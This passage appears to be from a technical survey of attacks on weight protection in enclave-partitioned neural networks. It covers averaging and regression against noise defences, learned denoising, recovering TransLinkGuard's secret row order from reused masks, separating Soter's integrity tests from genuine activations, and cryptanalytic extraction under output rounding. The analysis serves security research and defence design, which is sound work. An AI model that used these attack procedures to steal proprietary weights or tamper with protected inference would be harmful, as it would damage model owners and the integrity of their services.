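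The copied layer can be more accurate than the enclave's responses. Each output of the copy combines 4,096 weight errors of about 0.0001, which gives a typical output error of 0.0001 × √4,096 = 0.0064, compared with 0.01 in an enclave response. For large *N* the copy's output error is about σ√(*d*/*N*), even for genuine activations that vary much more in some directions than in others. The attacker pools thousands of responses, whereas honest customers use each response once and get its full noise.

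The attacker can improve the estimate further by submitting larger inputs. Multiplying every input by 10 divides the error in the estimated weights by 10, unless the enclave limits input size or increases the noise to match. A ReLU after the layer makes the attack only slightly harder. With noise, the attacker can't always tell a zero from a small positive output, but they can first estimate the weights roughly and then use only new inputs for which the rough estimate predicts a clearly positive weighted sum.

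Noise protects a block with two linear layers better. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja report in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction* that the original cryptanalytic attack by Carlini and colleagues relies on output differences of 10⁻¹¹ or less. Averaging noise of 0.01 down to that size would take 10¹⁸ repeats. The attacker instead has to compare inputs further apart, which works only if no neuron switches on or off between them. If the available distance is ten times shorter, measuring a slope to the same accuracy takes 100 times as many queries.

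No one seems to have published an experiment that uses regression to recover weights from the noisy activations of a partitioned network, but for a single linear layer, standard statistics leave little doubt that it would work. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that regression on numerical outputs tolerates noise without repeated queries. Spielman and colleagues, whose side-channel attack recovered weights from a real enclave, likewise suggest adding equations to compensate for measurement errors.

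Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared repeated queries with varied ones in *CREDIT*, which adds Gaussian noise to a network's embeddings (the internal lists of numbers that represent each input), mainly so that the owner can later recognise a stolen copy. With the total number of queries fixed, a copy trained on one response to each input reached 73% accuracy. Querying half as many inputs twice each reduced this to 51%, and querying a tenth as many ten times each reduced it to 17%.

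Shen and colleagues conclude that averaging is an impractical attack, but their experiment is poor evidence that noise prevents copying, because the attacker who did not try to remove the noise did best. The experiment also tested distillation through an ordinary query interface rather than weight recovery, and its fixed budget is more realistic for a paying customer than for someone who owns the device.

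### Noise fixed to the input

The enclave can stop an attacker from averaging away the noise over repeats of the same input by adding the same noise each time. It doesn't have to remember past queries, because it can compute the noise from the input and a secret key. *ADAGE* (Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2025) suggests assigning noise this way as an extension of its defence, but does not report testing it.

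All *k* responses to a repeated input are then identical, so averaging them does not reduce the noise. Regression works as before, because errors on different inputs are still independent. Such an enclave could have produced the four responses in the example above.

An attacker who wants one particular output can still average out the error by changing the input very slightly for each query, since the true output barely changes but the error is new each time. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes a similar method, the Smoothing Attack, which averages a classifier's predictions over several altered versions of the same input. The enclave could respond by giving nearby inputs the same error. The attacker would then have to use inputs that are further apart, as regression already does.

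### Stochastic rounding

Ordinary rounding moves a value to the nearest point on a grid. Stochastic rounding chooses at random between the grid points on either side, favoring the closer one. With a grid spacing *s* of 0.1, it turns 3.57 into 3.6 with probability 0.7 and into 3.5 with probability 0.3. The average response is 0.7 × 3.6 + 0.3 × 3.5 = 3.57, the value the enclave was supposed to hide.

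The expected output of stochastic rounding always equals the true value, so the rounding is a form of zero-mean noise. Its standard deviation is at most *s*/2, reached when the true value is halfway between two grid points. After *k* repeats, the typical error of the average is at most *s*/(2√*k*), which for this grid is 0.0005 after 10,000 repeats. Ordinary rounding would return 3.6 every time, so the attacker would learn nothing from the repeats.

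Stochastic rounding is also less accurate for honest customers. If the true values are spread evenly between grid points, its mean squared error is *s*²/6, twice that of ordinary rounding on the same grid. Noman and colleagues did not test stochastic rounding, but they expect it to interfere with their attack on rounded outputs. Since repeated queries reveal the underlying average, they treat its protection as dependent on how many queries the attacker can make. If the enclave makes the same random choice each time it receives an input, repeating queries no longer helps the attacker, but regression still works.

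### Errors that survive averaging

Averaging depends on errors that have mean zero and are independent, and a designer can choose errors that lack either property. If every response from a neuron contains an extra 0.05, the average of repeated responses converges on the wrong value, but regression absorbs the 0.05 into the neuron's bias and still finds the right weights. An error of 0.05 times the first entry of the input changes the recovered weights, because it is equivalent to making the first weight 0.05 larger. But the enclave is then serving everyone a layer with that larger weight, so the attacker has still copied the layer that customers use.

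Correlated errors also limit averaging. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average of *k* responses has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*), which never falls below ρσ². With ρ = 0.25, the typical error stays at or above σ/2 however many times the attacker repeats the query. However, if errors are correlated this way across different inputs, they share a common part, which the attacker can remove by also submitting a fixed reference input and subtracting its response. The common part also biases honest customers' results in the same direction for as long as it lasts.

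More generally, let *g*(*x*) be the average error for input *x*. Averaging the answers to repeated queries gives the attacker the true output plus *g*(*x*), which is also what customers receive on average. With many queries, least squares recovers the true layer plus the part of *g* that a linear layer can fit. On the attacker's inputs, that part is no larger in mean square than *g* itself. If the attacker's queries resemble ordinary use, the copy is therefore at worst about as wrong as the answers customers get. The enclave can do better only by making its errors larger for the attacker's queries than for everyone else's.

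Wang, Yang and Ding (2025), in *Model Privacy*, reach a similar conclusion from a general theory. They compare defences only at equal "utility loss", the average damage to honest users' responses, and score each defence by how many queries the attacker needs. If the added noise has the same distribution as the natural error in real-world data, a response is worth the same to the attacker as an example they collected themselves, so stealing the model is worthwhile whenever a query costs less than collecting an example.

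Wang, Yang and Ding argue that effective errors have to depend on the queries and on the attacker's learning method. They design separate defences against polynomial regression, kernel regression and neural networks. An adaptive attacker could switch to a method the defender has not prepared for.

Errors can also depend on the hidden weights. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a defence by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues that labels each query with a newly drawn, slightly different set of weights. Customers still get mostly correct answers, but labels close to the line between the two classes are nearly random. Efficient attacks concentrate their queries near that line, so neither majority voting nor the algorithm for noisy labels worked against the defence.

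A cruder attack did work. It chose random inputs in advance, multiplied each by its label (+1 or −1) and averaged the results. Errors in other directions cancelled out, leaving a vector pointing along the hidden weights. The attack took up to 10,000 queries for an error of 0.1 and about ten million for an error of 0.001. The same defence would be weaker on activations. If the enclave uses weights *w* + δ, where δ is random with mean zero, the response contains an error of δ·*x*, which has mean zero for any input, so ordinary regression removes it.

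The ADAGE defence sets its noise according to a user's whole query history. It protects graph neural networks, which make predictions about connected items such as members of a social network. The defence divides the training graph into communities and adds more noise as a user's queries touch more of them. Xu and colleagues assume that honest customers mostly stay within a few communities, while an attacker has to cover many. The table gives their results for one network architecture on one dataset.

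| Noise added to the responses | Accuracy of the attacker's copy | Accuracy for an honest customer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 89.9% |
| Constant, σ = 0.05 | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Constant, σ = 5 | 36.3% | 37.0% |
| ADAGE | 36.9% | 88.7% |

Constant noise hurt the attacker only when it hurt the customer just as much. Xu and colleagues say the attacker in this comparison received embeddings. But the copy's accuracy without noise is the same as the figure they give elsewhere for an attacker who received class probabilities, so it is unclear which kind of output they tested.

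They also let the attacker average repeated responses. Up to 200 repeats made little difference, and after 2,000 repeats a copy made from embeddings was still about 14% less accurate than one made without the defence. These results roughly match the square-root rule. Constant noise of 5 did about as much damage to the copy as ADAGE, and averaging reduces noise of that size to 0.35 after 200 repeats and 0.11 after 2,000. Reaching the harmless level of 0.05 would take 10,000 repeats. The attacker used at most 226 different inputs, so this would require about 2.3 million queries, which might deter a paying customer but not the owner of a device.

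ADAGE depends on honest customers querying only one part of the data. That may be reasonable for a company advertising to one social group, but a phone's owner could legitimately give an image classifier or a language model almost any input.

### Learning to undo the errors

A fixed distortion that averaging can't remove may still be predictable. An attacker who knows how the defence works can apply it to the outputs of their own models and train another network to reverse it. *D-DAE* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack of this kind. According to *QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the D-DAE attacker first trains "shadow models", whose clean outputs they can see, and then trains a generative model to restore clean outputs from disturbed ones.

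*Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* (2024) describes an attack with a similar design. One part infers which defence is in use and the other restores the outputs. Across five datasets and four defences, the attack raised the accuracy of stolen copies by up to 82.42%. It also gave promising results on commercial services from Microsoft Azure and Face++, whose defences the attacker did not know.

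Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) explain in *ModelGuard* that the restoring network learns to approximate the average of all the clean outputs that could have produced the observed response, weighted by how likely each is, because this guess has the smallest expected squared error. Their own attack approximates the average by brute force, using a table of clean outputs and their distorted versions. They leave random distortions out of the analysis because an attacker with unlimited queries can repeat a query and average the responses until the randomness is gone. If the noise has zero mean, that average is the clean output.

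The size of the noise determines how much of it an attacker can remove from a single response. If the clean values and the noise are normally distributed with variances 1 and σ², the best estimate divides the error variance by 1 + σ². This halves the variance when σ = 1, but reduces it by only 0.01% when σ = 0.01. Learned removal is therefore most useful when the noise is heavy, or when clean outputs follow strong patterns, as confidence scores do. For light noise on activations, regression over many responses is much more effective.

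Tang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error of every such attack. For *N* responses of *C* numbers each, the total expected squared error after recovery is at least (*NC*/2π*e*) × exp(2*h*/*NC*), where *h* is the entropy of the clean outputs given the returned ones, a measure of how uncertain the clean outputs remain. When a defence has a high *h*, many different clean outputs are consistent with the returned ones. They base their own defence on this bound and require it to keep the top label unchanged and alter the confidence scores only by a limited amount.

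These recovery attacks worked on final outputs, mostly confidence scores. When activations are exposed, the device's owner could build shadow models more easily by starting from the exposed layers and the related public model.

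## Masks drawn from a precomputed set

Unlike noise, a mask leaves no error in the customer's answers, because the enclave removes it when the GPU returns its result. For an activation *a*, a mask *m* and weights *W*, with activations written as rows, the GPU returns (*a* + *m*)*W* = *aW* + *mW*. The enclave then subtracts *mW*, which it stored in advance, to get *aW*.

### Why a fresh mask hides the activation

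Suppose the system computes modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. The activation is (4, 3) and one column of *W* is (2, 1), so the correct output is 11. The enclave draws the mask (40, 90) and sends (44, 93). The GPU computes 2×44 + 93 = 181, which leaves a remainder of 80. The stored mask product is 2×40 + 90 = 170, which leaves a remainder of 69. Subtracting the second remainder from the first gives 80 − 69 = 11.

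The device's owner sees only (44, 93). The activation (7, 1) with the mask (37, 92) would have given the same pair, and for every other possible activation there is exactly one mask that would too. If the enclave picks each entry of the mask uniformly at random from 0 to 100, all those masks are equally likely, and the pair contains no information about the activation. This protection holds only if each mask is used once. If the enclave later hides (6, 3) with the same mask, it sends (46, 93), and the owner can subtract the first message from the second to learn that the two activations differ by (2, 0).

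The subtraction is exact, but converting the values to integers beforehand loses some precision. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) cites accuracy losses of up to 0.5% for the image networks in Slalom and up to 1.9% for the language models in a later system, TwinShield. SpliTEE skips the conversion by adding large random numbers in floating-point arithmetic and subtracting their effect afterwards. Larger masks hide more but leave larger rounding errors, so the designers have to choose a size that does not harm the answers. SpliTEE hides users' prompts from a provider who already knows the weights, so it is not a defence against model theft.

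### The cost of preparing masks

Computing *mW* takes the same number of multiplications as computing *aW*, so using the GPU saves the enclave no work unless *mW* is computed before the inference. *TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a design for protecting language models on customers' devices, proposes that either the model owner or the enclave compute these products offline. It reports that the enclave's extra work is less than 0.1% of the model's arithmetic, excluding the preparation of the masks.

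Each product works for only one activation, so a long answer needs a large stock. Saini and colleagues consider LLaMA-3 8B, a language model with 32 layers. In each layer, the matrix that needs masked inputs turns 14,336 numbers into 4,096. They estimate that a 128 MB enclave has room for at most 56 masks per layer with their products, which would run out after 56 tokens at one mask per token. The enclave could keep encrypted products in ordinary memory instead, but its processor would still have to compute them, which took more than 70 milliseconds per layer, or over two seconds per token, in their benchmarks.

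The enclave can save a lot of memory and time by storing a small, fixed set of *K* secret vectors *n*₁, …, *n*ₖ together with their products *n*₁*W*, …, *n*ₖ*W*. For each query, it draws random coefficients α₁, …, αₖ and uses the mask *m* = α₁*n*₁ + … + αₖ*n*ₖ. The same combination of the stored products gives *mW*. With *K* = 10, this reduces the memory for each layer from 224 MB, the size of the whole matrix, to 0.7 MB, and the time from 70 milliseconds to 0.23 milliseconds. When Saini and colleagues timed the protocol on a real SGX enclave with a 128-token prompt, the first token of the answer took 3.61 seconds with stored vectors and 187 seconds with fresh masks. Their enclave code ran on a single thread, so a better implementation could probably shorten both times.

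*TransLinkGuard* describes a one-time mask and never mentions a fixed set of masks. Saini and colleagues argue that anyone who used the design for a large language model would need a fixed set, and they attacked that variant. Their attack is therefore evidence against the shortcut of using a fixed set, not against TransLinkGuard as published.

### Finding the secret order

TransLinkGuard disguises the weights by shuffling the rows of each matrix into a secret order, which changes from layer to layer. The GPU gets the right result only if the entries of the activation arrive in the matching order, so the enclave reorders them. Without a mask, an attacker could compare the numbers going into the enclave with the numbers coming out, so the enclave adds the mask to the activation before shuffling the sum.

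Every mask built from *K* stored vectors lies in the same *K*-dimensional subspace, the set of all combinations of those vectors. In a small example, the activations have three entries and the only stored vector is (1, 2, 4). The secret order moves the first entry to the third position, the second to the first and the third to the second. An attacker submits (0, 0, 0), and the enclave chooses the coefficient 3 and returns the shuffled mask, (6, 12, 3). The attacker now knows that every shuffled mask is a multiple of (2, 4, 1).

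Next the attacker submits (1, 0, 0). The enclave chooses the coefficient 5, adds (5, 10, 20), shuffles the result and returns (10, 20, 6). This would be a multiple of (2, 4, 1) if the last number were 5. The extra 1 is in the third position, so the shuffle moves the first entry there. The attacker doesn't need to know the coefficient in advance, so choosing a new random one for every query doesn't prevent the attack.

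Saini and colleagues do the same with *K* stored vectors. They submit slightly more than *K* all-zero inputs and find a matrix *Q* whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace of shuffled masks. The matrix *C* = *I* − *QQ*ᵀ maps any shuffled mask to zero. They then submit one input for each entry of the activation, with a 1 in that entry and zeros elsewhere. If the 1 ends up in position *k*, multiplying the response by *C* gives column *k* of *C*, so the attacker can look up the position.

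Once the attacker knows the order, they put the exposed rows of the weight matrix back in their places. Similar queries to the enclave's next step reveal the order used in the following layer, so the attacker can work through the whole model, starting at the input. Unlike ArrowMatch, the attack needs no related public model and no training, and it recovers the weights exactly.

Saini and colleagues tested the attack on simulations of the protocol with ten stored vectors. The table gives the work needed to recover one layer's secret order with single-threaded code.

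| Model | Entries in each masked activation | Queries | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,336 | 14,346 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 21,514 | 14.3 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,672 | 28,682 | 25.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,248 | 53,258 | 100.7 |

At these speeds, all 32 layers of the smallest model would take a little over three hours, and all 126 layers of the largest would take almost nine days. Saini and colleagues report that the rebuilt LLaMA-3 8B scored 82.34% on a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original. The rebuilt model produced 240 tokens a second, compared with 18 for the version that depended on the enclave.

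The attack failed with fewer than *K* all-zero queries and always succeeded with *K* or more. An attacker who does not know *K* can find it by counting the linearly independent responses, since that number stops growing at *K*. Building each mask from a random selection of the stored vectors only increased the number of queries needed, because the masks all lie in the same subspace.

Storing more vectors slowed the attack in proportion to *K* but did not stop it. For LLaMA-3 8B, a set of about 3,190 vectors and their products would contain as many numbers as the weight matrix, and combining them would take as long as preparing a fresh mask. Even then, the masks would cover less than a quarter of the 14,336 dimensions. Liu and colleagues exploited a related weakness in ArrowCloak's shared vector.

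The main requirement is that the attacker can submit any input to the enclave. The earlier layers of a real model would hardly ever produce an activation with a single 1 and thousands of zeros, but an attacker who controls the GPU can substitute one, and TransLinkGuard's protocol does not check for this.

In principle, an attacker might need only genuine activations to recover the secret order, because they see each activation before and after the enclave masks it. With somewhat more than 14,346 sufficiently varied pairs, they could solve for weighted sums of the masked entries that equal weighted sums of the original entries whatever the mask. Matching the weights in those sums would reveal the order. Saini and colleagues did not test this version of the attack.

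### Telling the integrity checks from real work

*SOTER* (Shen, Qi and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that tests the GPU in every inference to catch false values. For each operation it outsources, Soter prepares ten random inputs and computes the correct outputs inside the enclave. An attacker would soon recognise these inputs if Soter sent the same ten every time, so it combines some of them with random coefficients and sends the result to the GPU along with the genuine activation.

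The operations are linear, so Soter can calculate the expected output with little computation. If the inputs *m*₁ and *m*₂ have the outputs *F*(*m*₁) and *F*(*m*₂), then the correct output for 2*m*₁ + 3*m*₂ is 2*F*(*m*₁) + 3*F*(*m*₂). If the GPU returns anything else, Soter can stop the inference.

As evidence that the checks work, Shen and colleagues report that the distances between test vectors followed the same kind of distribution as those for normal inputs. They also made 10,000 random changes to the weights outside the enclave, and Soter detected all of them, 99.9% within ten tests, with no false alarms. But changing the weights corrupts the answers to the tests as well as the genuine results, whereas an adaptive attacker would try to tell the two apart. The distances between vectors are also weak evidence about whether the vectors all lie in the same small subspace.

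Soter builds every test from the same ten inputs, so the tests all lie in one small subspace. Finding that subspace takes more effort than in the attack on TransLinkGuard, because the attacker never sees the tests without genuine activations mixed in. Saini and colleagues record two separate groups of inferences, each with slightly more inferences than there are stored inputs. The vectors in each group span a space that includes all the possible tests and that group's genuine activations. The genuine activations differ between the groups, so only the tests are in both spaces.

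In three dimensions, for example, a group with one stored test input and one genuine activation spans a plane, and the planes of two such groups meet in a line along the test input they share. In the full-sized case, the attacker finds the overlap by solving a system of linear equations. They then compute the correct result for any vector inside the overlap and tamper with the others.

In simulations of Soter's protocol, the attack reliably separated tests from genuine activations once each group contained ten inferences. Saini and colleagues drew the genuine activations from a normal distribution, but real activations tend to share some directions, which would enlarge the overlap. This probably wouldn't help the defender much, because the tests would still be inside the overlap, and the attacker would mistake a genuine activation for a test only if it also lay entirely inside. Saini and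 colleagues say TSQP uses the same kind of check, but they simulated only Soter's.

Defeating the check lets the attacker feed the enclave values that no honest GPU would have returned. This does not reveal any weights by itself, but many weight-recovery attacks require it. Adding Soter's check to a system like TransLinkGuard would therefore provide little protection against the attack on the secret order.

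### Remedies

The direct remedy is to generate a fresh mask for every query. In tests by Saini and colleagues, this was 37 to 55 times slower than using stored vectors. With eight simultaneous requests, throughput was half a token per second with fresh masks and 18.6 tokens per second with stored vectors.

They also suggest that a trusted server could compute single-use products and send them to the enclave, which would then depend on a network connection. For LLaMA-3 8B, the products alone would be 32 × 4,096 numbers per token, or about half a megabyte at four bytes each. The server would also have to do nearly a quarter of the model's multiplications, because the matrices involved hold about 1.9 billion of its eight billion weights. That is a lot of data transfer and remote computation for a system meant to run on the customer's own device.

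An enclave could watch for suspicious inputs, such as repeated vectors of zeros, and slow down or end the session. Saini and colleagues did not test this defense. They accept that it might make their attack harder but say the underlying flaw would remain. It would also be of little use if an attack that used genuine activations worked.

*Slalom at the Carnival* (Bruhns, Berndt and colleagues, 2024) proposed a faster way to prepare masks for systems like Slalom. It relies on the subset sum problem, which is to work out which members of a list add up to a given total, and which can be very hard when the list is long. However, the attack by Saini and colleagues does not depend on knowing which stored vectors the enclave combined, so masks made from secret selections can resist it only if the list is long enough that the masks do not all fall in a small subspace. Saini and colleagues consider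 it an open problem to design a fast protocol that uses fresh randomness for every query.

The TransLinkGuard, Soter and TSQP teams do not appear to have published a reply. Two of TSQP's designers have since worked on a different weakness. In *DistShield*, Song, Xiong and Sun (2026) found that existing disguises make the protected weights form unusual clusters, which an attacker can spot. They used these clusters to recover over 97% of a model's performance without any queries or training. Their replacement protects only 0.013% of the weights and adds 11% to the enclave's computing time.

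## Rounding the outputs of small ReLU networks

An attacker can average away fresh noise by repeating a query, but not ordinary rounding. Rounding looks most useful on a shielded block with two linear layers, where plain regression fails. Carlini and colleagues' 2020 attack can separate the neurons in such a block, but it depends on tiny differences between outputs, which rounding erases.

### Finding one neuron

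A ReLU network is linear as long as none of its neurons switches on or off. If an attacker moves the input along a straight line, the graph of the output is therefore a chain of straight segments, and each kink marks a neuron switching. Carlini and colleagues use the term "critical point" for an input at which a neuron's sum is exactly zero.

To find a kink, the attacker measures the slope of the output at both ends of an interval. If the slopes differ, the interval contains at least one kink. The attacker then extends the two end segments until they meet, which is quicker than repeatedly halving the interval. If the true output at the meeting point matches the predicted value, the interval almost certainly has a single kink, located at that point. Otherwise, the attacker halves the interval and tries again.

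Suppose the network computes 3 max(0, *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ − 4) + max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂ + 5). The input (2, 1) is a critical point of the first neuron, and the second neuron's sum there is 6. As *x*₁ increases through this point, the slope of the output goes from 1 to 4, a change of 3. As *x*₂ increases through it, the slope goes from −1 to 5, a change of 6. The second neuron contributes the same slope on both sides, so it doesn't affect these changes. The changes are in the ratio 1 to 2, the same as the first neuron's weights.

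The attacker can't tell how much of each change comes from the neuron's own weights and how much from the 3 that multiplies its output, but functional recovery doesn't require knowing this scale. If the attacker sets the weights to (1, 2), the bias must be −4 to make the sum zero at (2, 1).

The sign does matter, but the change of slope doesn't reveal it, because max(0, *z*) and max(0, −*z*) differ by *z*, which has no kink. To find the sign, the attacker changes this neuron's sum while keeping the other neuron's sum fixed. Adding the same number to both inputs does this, because *x*₁ − *x*₂ stays the same. Moving from (2, 1) to (3, 2) raises the output from 6 to 15, while moving to (1, 0) leaves it at 6. The neuron is therefore off at (1, 0), and its weights are (1, 2) and not (−1, −2). Once the attacker knows every neuron in the layer, they can find the final linear layer by ordinary regression.

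### Wider and deeper networks

The sign test generally fails when a layer has more neurons than inputs, as in most transformer blocks, because the attacker can no longer change one sum alone. In the original attack, Carlini and colleagues tried every combination of signs, which for 30 neurons means more than a billion. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a much faster method by Canales-Martínez and colleagues. The attacker nudges the input in the direction that affects the target neuron most, checks which way the output changes more, and takes a majority vote over many critical points. Foerster and colleagues found that about 15 votes per neuron were enough and more votes rarely corrected a wrong answer. In their larger networks, recovering the signs took as little as 0.002% of the total time.

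A network with several hidden layers has critical points from all of them, and the attacker has to work out which belong to the first. A first-layer neuron gives the same weight ratios at all its critical points, while the ratios measured for a deeper neuron change as earlier neurons switch on or off. The attacker therefore collects many critical points and keeps the ratios that recur. After recovering the first layer, they can compute its outputs and treat them as the inputs to the second.

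But the attacker can't set those inputs freely. About half of the first layer's neurons output zero for any given query, which hides the weights attached to them, so the attacker has to combine partial measurements from several critical points. Errors also grow with depth. Carlini and colleagues report that an error of 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, enough to prevent recovery of the third. They corrected this by using the rough copy to predict new critical points, then finding the real ones nearby, which reduced the relative error in a layer's weights from about 2⁻¹⁵ to 2⁻³⁵.

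Their largest target had 784 inputs, one layer of 128 hidden neurons and about 100,000 parameters. They copied it in under an hour with about three million queries, and the copy's output differed from the original's by at most 2⁻²⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Deeper networks have proved much harder to copy. Foerster and colleagues attacked a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained on images of handwritten digits. After 36 hours they had recovered six of the 16 neurons in the fourth layer and none in the eighth. An attacker would not face this difficulty with a shielded block that has only one hidden layer.

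### Rounding away the differences

The original attack takes input steps short enough that no other neuron switches, so it relies on output differences of 10⁻¹¹ or less. In an MIT course report, Noman and colleagues tested the effect of rounding each network output to the nearest multiple of *s* = 2^(1−*N*). This gives 2^*N* possible values between −1 and 1, so they call *N* the number of bits.

At *N* = 32, *s* is about 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Two outputs that differ by 10⁻¹¹ usually round to the same number, so the attacker measures no difference. About one time in 47, they round to different numbers and appear about 47 times as far apart as they are.

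Noman and colleagues ran the original attack on networks with layer widths of 20-10-1, 40-20-1 and 10-15-15-1. A 20-10-1 network has 20 inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output. They trained three networks of each kind from different random starting points. The attack succeeded on eight of the nine when *N* was 64, and on none when *N* was 32, 16, 8 or 4.

At *N* = 32, rounding changed the output by only about 10⁻¹⁰ of its average size. This is larger than the noise in 64-bit arithmetic, which Foerster and colleagues say is precise to about 10⁻¹⁵, although Noman and colleagues describe it as smaller. Still, no customer would notice an error of 10⁻¹⁰, so rounding looked like a defence that would not make the outputs less useful.

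### Measuring slopes over wide windows

Noman and colleagues then designed an attack for rounded outputs, called step-spacing. The output is linear between kinks, so its slope is the same over a wide window as over a narrow one. The attacker queries two points at a distance *R* on either side of a centre and divides the difference in outputs by 2*R*. Rounding moves each output by at most *s*/2, so the difference is wrong by at most *s* and the slope by at most *s*/(2*R*).

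If the two outputs are 64 rounding steps apart, the error is at most 1/64 of the slope, or about 1.6%. For a slope of 1, this requires a window 64*s* wide, which is about 0.0005 at *N* = 18 and 0.5 at *N* = 8. Entries of the test inputs had a typical size of 1, so a window of 0.5 has a good chance of containing a kink.

The attack widens each window until it covers 64 rounding steps. To check for kinks, it tests whether the output at the centre is about halfway between the outputs at the ends, and it shrinks the window if not. It rejects any point where the window can't cover at least four steps. It measures the slope for every input this way at many points along random lines. If exactly one neuron switches between one point and the next, the change in slopes gives that neuron's weights up to scale and sign. The attack collects about 200 such changes, groups those that point in similar directions,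 and takes the median of each group. It then searches over the signs and fits the final layer by regression to complete the copy.

Larger steps also help the attacker when the network has smooth activation functions. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) reports that, with outputs rounded to four decimal places, the alignment between the recovered and true weight directions rose from 0.33 at a step of 0.01 to 0.92 at a step of 0.3.

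The table shows how step-spacing performed. The successes are for six small networks, three 20-10-1 and three 40-20-1. The last two columns are for a single 80-40-1 network, with the copy's average error given as a share of the target's average output.

| *N* | Change in output from rounding | Window for a slope of 1 | Successes | Copy's error, 80-40-1 | Queries, 80-40-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
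| 32 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00000003 | 6 of 6 | 12% | 7.7 million |
| 20 | not reported | 0.0001 | 6 of 6 | 11% | 9.0 million |
| 18 | not reported | 0.0005 | 5 of 6 | 35% | 12.2 million |
| 16 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.002 | 1 of 6 | 68% | 31.5 million |
| 8 | 10⁻³ | 0.5 | 0 of 6 | 74% | 47.8 million |
| 4 | a few percent | 8 | 0 of 6 | attack failed | 46.1 million |

Success drops sharply between *N* = 18 and *N* = 16. For a 20-10-1 network, Noman and colleagues also varied the number of lines, the number of points per line and the grouping threshold, one at a time. The copy's error stayed at or below 30% at *N* = 18 and never fell below 60% at *N* = 16. More queries did not help either.

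They use a lenient threshold for success, counting a copy as useful if its average error is less than half the average size of the target's output. A copy that always outputs zero would have an error of 100%. At fine settings, copies of the smaller networks had errors well below the threshold, as low as about 0.01% at *N* = 32, but were still far less precise than those from the original attack on unrounded outputs. The networks are also tiny, with at most about 3,300 parameters, and all of them returned one number through an ordinary query interface, with no enclave.

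### Is eight bits safe?

Noman and colleagues conclude that rounding to *N* = 8 is safe. They say the drop occurs because, at 16 bits or fewer, a window wide enough to cover the required number of steps usually contains a kink.

Their result for a deeper network does not fit this conclusion, because by their own threshold the attack succeeded at a setting they call safe. They extended step-spacing to a 10-15-15-1 network and obtained copies with errors of 11.7% at *N* = 32, 12.2% at *N* = 16 and 11.4% at *N* = 8. The attack failed only at *N* = 4. They call the result, which comes from a single network, preliminary. Still, the error hardly changed as the rounding became about 17 million times coarser, so most of it probably had another source.

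A better attack would probably also work on the other networks at lower *N*. Step-spacing is designed to estimate every slope to the same relative accuracy, so it needs a very wide window for an input with little influence on the output, even though a small absolute error in that slope would not hurt the attack.

The attack also makes little use of the places where the rounded output jumps. Noman and colleagues point out that a jump occurs exactly where the true output passes the midpoint between two rounded values. An attacker could locate each jump to ten decimal places in about 27 queries by repeatedly halving an interval around it. At two neighbouring jumps on the same straight segment, the true outputs differ by exactly *s*, so dividing *s* by the distance between the jumps gives the slope with almost no rounding error. For a slope of 1 at *N* = 8, the jumps are 0.0078 apart, so a window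 of 0.016 is enough to include two of them, whereas step-spacing needs a window of 0.5.

Noman and colleagues do not report trying this. It would require the enclave to compute precisely before rounding and to accept inputs with many decimal places, so rounding the inputs too would make it harder. Attacks on label-only outputs already do something similar by searching for the exact inputs at which the label changes.

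### Rounding the weights or the whole computation

Noman and colleagues also rounded the weights without rounding the outputs. The original attack still worked almost perfectly with 16-bit weights and failed only at eight bits. The rounded network differs slightly from the original, but it still has straight segments and sharp kinks and still returns precise outputs. The attacker therefore recovers the rounded weights, which are the same ones customers use, so the copy works as well as the product.

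Deployed networks often compute everything at low precision, which introduces small errors at every step. In *Beyond Scalar Probes*, Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this on networks with 784 inputs and one layer of eight or 32 hidden neurons. They gave each method an approximate critical point and measured how accurately it recovered that neuron's weights and bias, scaled to a standard length. With the original method on trained networks, the largest error in any of these numbers was typically about 10⁻¹⁰ in 64-bit arithmetic, 0.004 in 32-bit and 0.2 in 16-bit. Only 1–2% of attempts in 16-bit arithmetic isolated a single neuron.

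Wide windows, which had overcome output rounding, made the results worse here. In trained networks, 44% of the windows that passed the check for kinks in 32-bit arithmetic still contained one, because arithmetic errors hid it. In 64-bit arithmetic, none of 14,400 did. The typical largest error in 32-bit arithmetic was 0.049 with wide windows and 0.0008 with short ones.

The method that reached 0.0008 used all the network's outputs. When a neuron switches, the slopes of all the outputs change in proportion to the same set of weights, so each output provides another measurement of those weights. For trained networks in 32-bit arithmetic, combining the outputs reduced the error in the recovered direction about 18-fold compared with using one output, without any extra queries. An enclave that passes a whole list of activations to the next layer would give an attacker the same advantage, which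 was not available in the MIT tests because those networks had only one output.

Low-precision arithmetic inside the enclave therefore seems to hinder these attacks more than rounding the results of a precise computation does. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) likewise treats the attacks as inapplicable to the larger image networks it studies, which use 16-bit arithmetic.

### Making the neurons alike

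A model owner can also make neurons harder to tell apart. *Train to Defend* (Kurian and Aysu, 2025) describes a defence, usually called TraintoDefend, that adds a training penalty for differences between the weights of neurons in the same layer. For two neurons with weights (1, 2) and (1, 2.2), the penalty is proportional to 0.2² = 0.04. The defence adds no work when the network runs, which would suit an enclave with little computing power.

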